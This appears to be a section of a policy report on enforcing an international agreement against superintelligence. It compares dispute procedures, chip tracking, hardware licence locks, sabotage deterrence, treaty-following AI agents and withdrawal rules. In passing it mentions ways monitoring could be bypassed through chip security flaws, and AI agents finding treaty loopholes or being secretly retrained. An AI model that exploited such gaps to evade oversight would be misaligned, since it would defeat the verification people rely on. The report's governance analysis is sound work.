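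The African Union's founding treaty is a precedent for advance consent. It lets the organisation intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity, but only if the Union's assembly of leaders decides to do so. Article XII instead leaves the decision to whichever government wants to attack.

Another objection is that force is hardest to use where the draft needs it most, against the United States and China, because both have nuclear weapons. Members would promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocative and not to retaliate, but a nuclear power whose data centres had just been bombed would hardly feel bound by that promise. The threat is more credible against weaker countries. It would be especially dangerous for Taiwan, because Article XII also covers unlawful chip production, and China could accuse Taiwan of this to justify an attack.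 Taiwan's main legal protection under the draft would then be the ban on annexation, but China already claims the island.

Authorising force could also make governments less honest with inspectors. Members must concentrate their large chip clusters in declared facilities and give the agency a register of their locations, updated at least every 90 days. That register would make monitoring much easier but would also serve as a list of targets. Iran has kept inspectors out since the air strikes, arguing in part that inspections could help its attackers.

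The drafters defend acting before a ruling mainly by pointing to the scale of the danger. A footnote compares the creation of even one superintelligence by a country outside the treaty to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". If that is right, waiting for a ruling could kill everyone, and the usual limits on self-defence were not written for such a threat. Scher and colleagues also admit that monitoring can detect secret violations but cannot prevent open ones, so the agreement depends on enforcement. They would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and they cite earlier interventions against weapons programmes as precedents. They note that precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

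A defender of Article XII could add that a government convinced it faced imminent extinction would attack with or without permission. On that view, the article cannot prevent the attack, but it can require the attacker to explain itself and to stop once the danger has passed. This is a reasonable argument for having rules about force, but a weaker one for letting each government decide alone whether the evidence is credible, since the Council could at least test that evidence first in a rapid vote.

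### Proposals with other ways of enforcing limits

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence instead of a referee. They argue that rivals would sabotage any country that sought dominance through AI, starting with covert cyberattacks and possibly escalating to strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. Each government would judge the threat from its own intelligence gathering. To avoid escalation, they recommend measures such as telling rivals in advance how a government would respond.

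This approach avoids slow treaty negotiations and makes explicit that states may act alone. But it gives a wrongly accused government no procedure for proving its innocence, and secret sabotage can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary attack or accident.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a gentler system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would check whether each country regulated its AI companies properly and would certify those that did. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell chips to those countries. The system resembles the certificate rules for oil tankers. An accused country would have to show that it met the standard, so if it refused to cooperate, it would lose trade instead of blocking the case.

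The penalty is also proportionate and easy to reverse, and members could apply it without attacking anyone. But the proposal covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a secret military project. Excluding the United States or China from trade would also be very expensive for everyone else, and governments might certify them to avoid that cost.

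## Which dispute procedures could work for an agreement on advanced AI

Trade penalties may take years to change a government's behaviour, and an attempt to build superintelligence might succeed sooner. The fastest route would probably be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) responds to an argument by David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft agreement with a two-member council, that a recursion could take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. The paper replies that most projections give months to years. A two-week dispute procedure would be fast enough if a recursion took months or years, but too slow if it took days or weeks.

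### What is new and what is familiar

Nobody can reliably undo the training of an AI model the way a government can lift a tariff or demolish a radar. The model is a file that its owner can copy, and inspectors could never be sure of finding every copy. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop dangerous systems before they are trained, because an agreement would otherwise also have to control every later use of the model.

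Private companies would hold much of the evidence, because they run most of the large data centres and keep the records of what their chips have done. A government might therefore not know whether a company on its territory had broken the agreement's limits. Intelligence services would hold much of the remaining evidence, and they would probably be as reluctant to show it as they were in the disputes over Soviet and Russian missiles.

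The United States and China would be parties to the most serious disputes, and on the two-member council they would also be the only judges. The permanent members of the Security Council have a similar double role, but a government without a veto can at least ask thirteen other members for support.

As in earlier cases, an accuser would fear that inspectors might find nothing, and a powerful state could ignore a ruling. But AI, like nuclear technology, depends on material that is hard to make. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest details. Inspectors could therefore count AI chips from the factory onwards, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium.

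### One suspected data centre, four procedures

Suppose satellite images suggest that country B has an undeclared data centre with as much computing power as 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Country A suspects that B is training a prohibited model there. B says the building contains ordinary computers for weather forecasting, which the agreement does not cover.

At half speed, the site would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 2.3 days. The table shows how much computing B could do between A's complaint and the first action under each procedure. All the timetables and costs are assumptions. Each hour of interruption costs $20,000, the price of renting 10,000 H100s at $2 an hour each.

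| Procedure | Days to action | Computing done by then | Who can block it | Cost to B if A is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council that decides by consensus | 7 to an inspection if B agrees, otherwise never | 3 times the limit, or more | Any council member, including B | Almost nothing, though A remains suspicious |
| Inspection unless the council blocks it | 1½ to entry, 6 to a report | 0.6 times the limit | 12 of 15 council members | $1.7 million and some exposed secrets |
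| Snapback of penalties | 15 | 6 times the limit | Nobody, if A has a veto | $3 billion in lost trade |
| Automatic halt while a panel decides | 1 to the halt, 11 to a ruling | 0.4 times the limit | Nobody at first; the panel can lift it | $4.8 million |

The consensus council gives B five days to explain itself, then takes a day to vote and a day to open the site. It protects an innocent government well, but a guilty one can block access by voting no. A would then have to choose between acting alone and living with its suspicion, as it did before the agreement existed.

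The second procedure follows the Chemical Weapons Convention. When A requests an inspection of B, the council has 12 hours to stop it. B then has another 24 hours to open the site, and inspectors work for three and a half days and report a day later. If A and B cannot vote, a council of 15 has 13 voters. B needs 12 of them to block the inspection, because blocking requires three-quarters of the full council. A council made up only of the United States and China could not use this rule, because neither could vote in a dispute between them.

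No government has ever requested a chemical weapons inspection, and faster procedures would not solve that problem. The draft lets the agency's staff prompt inspections. An agreement could also send inspectors to randomly chosen sites, so that a visit would not always be an accusation.

The snapback timetable allows 15 days, five for discussion and ten for a vote, compared with 65 under the Iran deal. If the United States had relaxed its export controls on AI chips as part of the agreement, for example, it could restore them despite China's objections. But B's existing chips would keep running, so B might not feel the shortage for months. The table assumes that penalties cost B $1 billion a month and take three months to lift. Imposing penalties on that scale by mistake could destroy the agreement, so snapback suits a proven violation, or a refusal to admit inspectors, much better than a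 suspicion.

Article VII of the draft by Scher and colleagues is a partial model for the automatic halt. If the agency cannot verify what the chips in a declared facility are doing, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must confirm that they stay off. The scenario extends that rule to a suspected site. B would have a day to switch off its computers, and a panel would then have ten days to decide whether they contained AI chips that B should have declared.

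Halts are cheap in this example even if most accusations are wrong. If A made nine mistaken accusations for each correct one, the nine unnecessary halts would cost about $43 million. But the same halt at a data centre with a million chips would cost $480 million, and a rival might demand halts to slow its competitor down. Even if the draft's cap of 20 inspections a year also applied to halts, a rival could close one site for 200 days a year with ten-day halts. The agreement would therefore need a limit on halts at each site, and perhaps a deposit that the accuser would lose if the panel found its evidence frivolous.

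The choice of panel members could also cause delay. Each side could name one expert, and the other three could be drawn by lot from an agreed list. To avoid the problem that stopped NAFTA's panels, an outside official would have to fill any seat that a government left empty and complete the list if the parties could not agree on it. The agreement should specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. B's expert would have a reason to stall if the halt ended at that point, and A's expert would have one if the halt continued.

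A halt works best together with an inspection, because someone also has to confirm that the computers are off. B could switch off the site after one day and restart it after six, when the inspectors reported. This would cut the cost of a false accusation to $2.4 million. The panel would be needed only if the two sides disagreed about what the inspectors had found.

B might still refuse to switch anything off, and no panel could force a nuclear power to comply. But every member could see the refusal, even if only A's intelligence service had seen the evidence for the original accusation. A joint response could then be easier to organise, because governments would be responding to an open breach instead of a suspicion that few of them can check.

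### What a referee could find out

These procedures can start only after somebody has found a suspected facility. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and divided verification into three tasks: checking that known chips are used within the rules, bringing newly made chips under control, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible even as dangerous training requires fewer chips. Finding hidden facilities is the weakest point because smaller sites are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings, and there are far more buildings to check.

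Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence suggests that outsiders can detect most sites with the power of 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by satellite. In one test, software that identifies data centres from images found every facility above about that size and missed every smaller one in the sample. The estimate comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. It also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide sites, Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

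By contrast, the draft's monitoring threshold of 16 H100s is 1/625 of the size at which detection begins to fail. Even 100 H100s could exceed the draft's training limit in about eight months.

Using public records, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. It located the facilities for only 15% of them because it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unexplained.

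*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips instead of relying on searches for secret buildings. Disputes would then be about chip counts. If factory and sales records showed that B had received 50,000 more chips than it had declared, A would not need to name a building or reveal how it had found one. B would have to explain the difference, much as Iran had to explain its uranium traces.

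Staff can also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect this evidence to remain useful even if a violator spreads its computing over many small sites, because such a network would probably need many accomplices. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and inspectors could interview a large share of them. Small teams working on new methods with ordinary computers would be much harder to find. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including some for finding secret projects.

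A referee could ask the operator of a declared data centre to account for how it had used its chips. Inspectors would repeat a sample of the recorded jobs to check the records. The operator would then try to show that the unexplained time was too short for a prohibited training run. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take one H100 about 560,000 hours at half speed. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so it would have to account for over 92% of them. Because a violator could spread the run over many months, the site would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours over a year.

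That standard is demanding, and repeating the jobs also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart warned that most of the methods they studied needed years of development. Until those methods are ready, inspectors would need much more physical access. With that access, a panel could judge a particular site fairly well, but it could not certify that a country had no hidden sites.

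### Hardware that lets each side halt the other

A government could have the technical ability to stop a rival's computing directly, instead of asking a referee to stop it. Scher and colleagues mention two ways to do this, though their draft requires neither. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large chip clusters that would permanently shut the clusters down. Or manufacturers could build a lock into every new chip that would disable the chip unless several governments kept approving its licence.

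Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes this as members holding the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. A chip's licence might need a new digital signature from both governments every 30 days. If one government withheld its signature, the chip would stop working when the licence expired. The accused government could not veto the halt, and nobody would have to bomb a data centre to enforce it.

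The length of the licence determines how quickly refusing renewals would shut down a country's chips. With 30-day licences and evenly spread renewal dates, half of the chips would still be running after 15 days. With one-day licences, all of them would stop within a day, but a broken communications link could also shut them down that quickly.

The main political danger is that a government could use its key in an unrelated dispute. For example, during a crisis over Taiwan, either side could shut down AI systems that the other used in hospitals or banks. The other could retaliate in the same way, which might discourage abuse, but the side that depended less on AI would have less to lose. Giving keys to more countries would reduce the risk. If five governments held keys and a chip needed three signatures, no country could halt another's computing alone, but any three could do so together. The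 parties would then be voting on a halt and would have to settle the same questions about default rules as any council.

The technology is also unfinished. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a protective case and control what the chip could do. The case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In a 2026 paper, Finke still assumes that governments will not have such controls. Scher and colleagues warn that current chips probably have security flaws that chip owners could use to bypass monitoring.

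The locks would not help with the undeclared data centre if its chips were made before the agreement and never fitted with them. They would be most useful at declared sites, where they could carry out the automatic halt quickly. Even there, a government whose chips had stopped would want somebody to decide whether the halt was justified. A temporary lock would allow for that decision, while a permanent shutdown would make a mistake very expensive.

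### AI agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that generally follow their government's instructions but refuse any action that would break a designated treaty. For example, an agent ordered to attack another country's power grid would refuse if the treaty prohibited such attacks. The article calls this a "self-executing" commitment because the agent would apply the treaty before acting, without waiting for a complaint.

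The proposal responds to two problems. Governments do not want foreign inspectors to watch everything their AI agents do, because this would reveal military and commercial secrets, and the agents may become very good at finding loopholes. If a government could prove that its agents followed the treaty, other members would have less need to monitor each instruction.

But other members would have to check that the government used treaty-following agents and had not secretly replaced or retrained them. A government running a prohibited data centre could simply use ordinary agents, so the proposal does little to detect the violation in the scenario. It also does not address agents that private companies deploy, although companies do much of the work that an AI agreement would need to restrict.

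Members can also disagree about whether a rule applies. The United States treated the Krasnoyarsk radar as an early-warning radar in a prohibited place, while Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, which the ABM Treaty allowed. AI agents working for the two governments might have reached opposite conclusions too. The article considers having agents apply the standard rules for interpreting treaties, or appointing special arbitrators for agreements of this kind. The second option would bring back a referee, but the arbitrators would have fewer cases if agents from both sides agreed on the easy ones. The article also argues that governments should be legally responsible for what their agents do, so a government could not blame a breach on its software.

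Scher and Thiergart thought treaty-following agents were probably feasible with the AI systems of 2024, given a few years of research, but might be extremely difficult to build with more capable systems. The difficulty would resemble the general problem of making advanced AI do what people intend. An agreement against superintelligence exists mainly because nobody has solved that problem, so it cannot safely depend on a solution. Treaty-following agents look more promising for narrower commitments, such as a ban on cyberattacks against hospitals.

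### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose threats of sabotage, which need neither a referee nor new hardware. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage because their data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, their computer systems are poorly protected and their chip supply is fragile.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that such a system would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt the other's projects. Critics doubt that either condition would be met. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments cannot observe each other's progress well enough. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, warn that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja agree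 with these concerns but say they apply to any race for superintelligence. They think agreed warnings and more openness would make conflict less likely.

That reply is fair if the alternative is an uncontrolled race. It is a weaker argument against an agreement with inspections, because inspections would give governments better information before they decided whether to attack.

Whether sabotage could come in time depends on how fast an intelligence recursion would be, which is disputed. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines an earlier proposal to bomb rogue data centres. That proposal depended on outsiders being able to detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress before a smarter-than-human system emerged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments could set earlier limits if a recursion proved too fast. They also argue that limits can be somewhat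 vague, since the United States has deterred attacks on its power grid without saying exactly what would provoke a response.

Vague limits are more dangerous when the response comes first. A country that is unsure how the United States would react to a cyberattack can avoid launching one, but an AI company may not know whether its next research project looks like a bid for dominance.

Rehman and his colleagues also argue that the threat may not deter, because stopping a project voluntarily costs a state about as much as losing it to sabotage. This is close to Iklé's complaint about responses that only restore the balance. A determined state keeps going if

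(1 − *s*) × *V* > *K* + *s* × *C*

where *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds, *V* is the value of winning, *K* is the cost of the project and *C* is any further cost that the sabotage imposes. Suppose that *V* is 100, *K* is 5 and *s* is 0.9. If sabotage only ends the project, *C* is 0 and the state expects to gain 10 for a cost of 5, so it keeps going.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow such a state down, because it would have to spend heavily on protection. If protection raised *K* to 12, the state in the example would give up. But protection should also make sabotage less likely to succeed. If *s* fell to 0.8, the expected gain would be 20, and the state would continue. The reply therefore depends on protection adding more to the state's costs than to its expected gain. They add that a rival that protected its project and refused to negotiate would reveal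 its hostile intentions, which could justify stronger measures.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence in principle but warns that the situation would become dangerously unstable if AI projects were well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, because missile strikes would then be the only credible threat left.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether one country could gain a decisive lead, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. They also doubt that a state could reliably retaliate or identify who had sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a short lead could become decisive if AI systems began to improve themselves. They say sabotage does not depend on retaliation, because rivals would disrupt a project before it succeeded, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even when nobody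 knows who was responsible. But a victim unsure who attacked it could strike back at the wrong country.

In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared their approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. That comparison now looks weaker, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran again five months later and inspectors now have access to only one of its declared facilities. Sabotage might likewise delay an AI project while making it harder to see what remained of it. Even Hendrycks and Khoja, who support deterrence, expect its more stable forms to include international verification as well as threats.

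### Leaving the agreement

A member's last unilateral option is to withdraw, and the terms of withdrawal should depend on why it might leave. Finke imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries that limits computing power for AI training. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to reach the limit and starts building a data centre. The members need to be free of the limit before that country can overtake them. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal.

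Finke notes that this would be shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, and the Paris climate agreement requires a year. His recommendation assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's progress, and that construction does not get faster. If no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. He cites the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which no member could leave for about 14 years. That example is weak because several members had broken the treaty's terms or spirit before Japan gave notice.

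Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice because they are more worried about the departing member. They fear that one country's exit would start a new race, so a country that leaves must give up its chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains subject to Protective Actions. If an outsider threatened to overtake the members, the draft would have them stop the outsider rather than leave to compete with it. The choice between the two notice periods therefore depends partly on whether members could stop an outsider without starting a war.

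The longer notice period gives other members more warning. This could be valuable because a departing state with a million H100s could complete a training run a thousand times above the draft's limit in about 23 days, so almost all the warning would come from the notice period.

A government that believed its survival depended on advanced AI would be the least likely to hand over its chips before leaving the agreement. It might stay and cheat, or leave at once and dare the others to attack. Finke warns that giving members too little freedom makes violations more likely. A notice period somewhat longer than four months, with inspections until the last day, may be easier to enforce than a promise to hand over chips before leaving.

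A treaty can keep a state liable after it leaves by providing that a panel will finish cases about its earlier conduct, as the International Court of Justice did after Colombia withdrew from the Pact of Bogotá. It is much more doubtful that a former member can remain bound by its consent to a future military attack.

Both proposals also let a member leave when it decides that extraordinary events justify it, and neither specifies who settles a disagreement about such a withdrawal. A panel could at least determine within days whether the member had given proper notice and when its obligations would end. Governments have never settled either question for North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.
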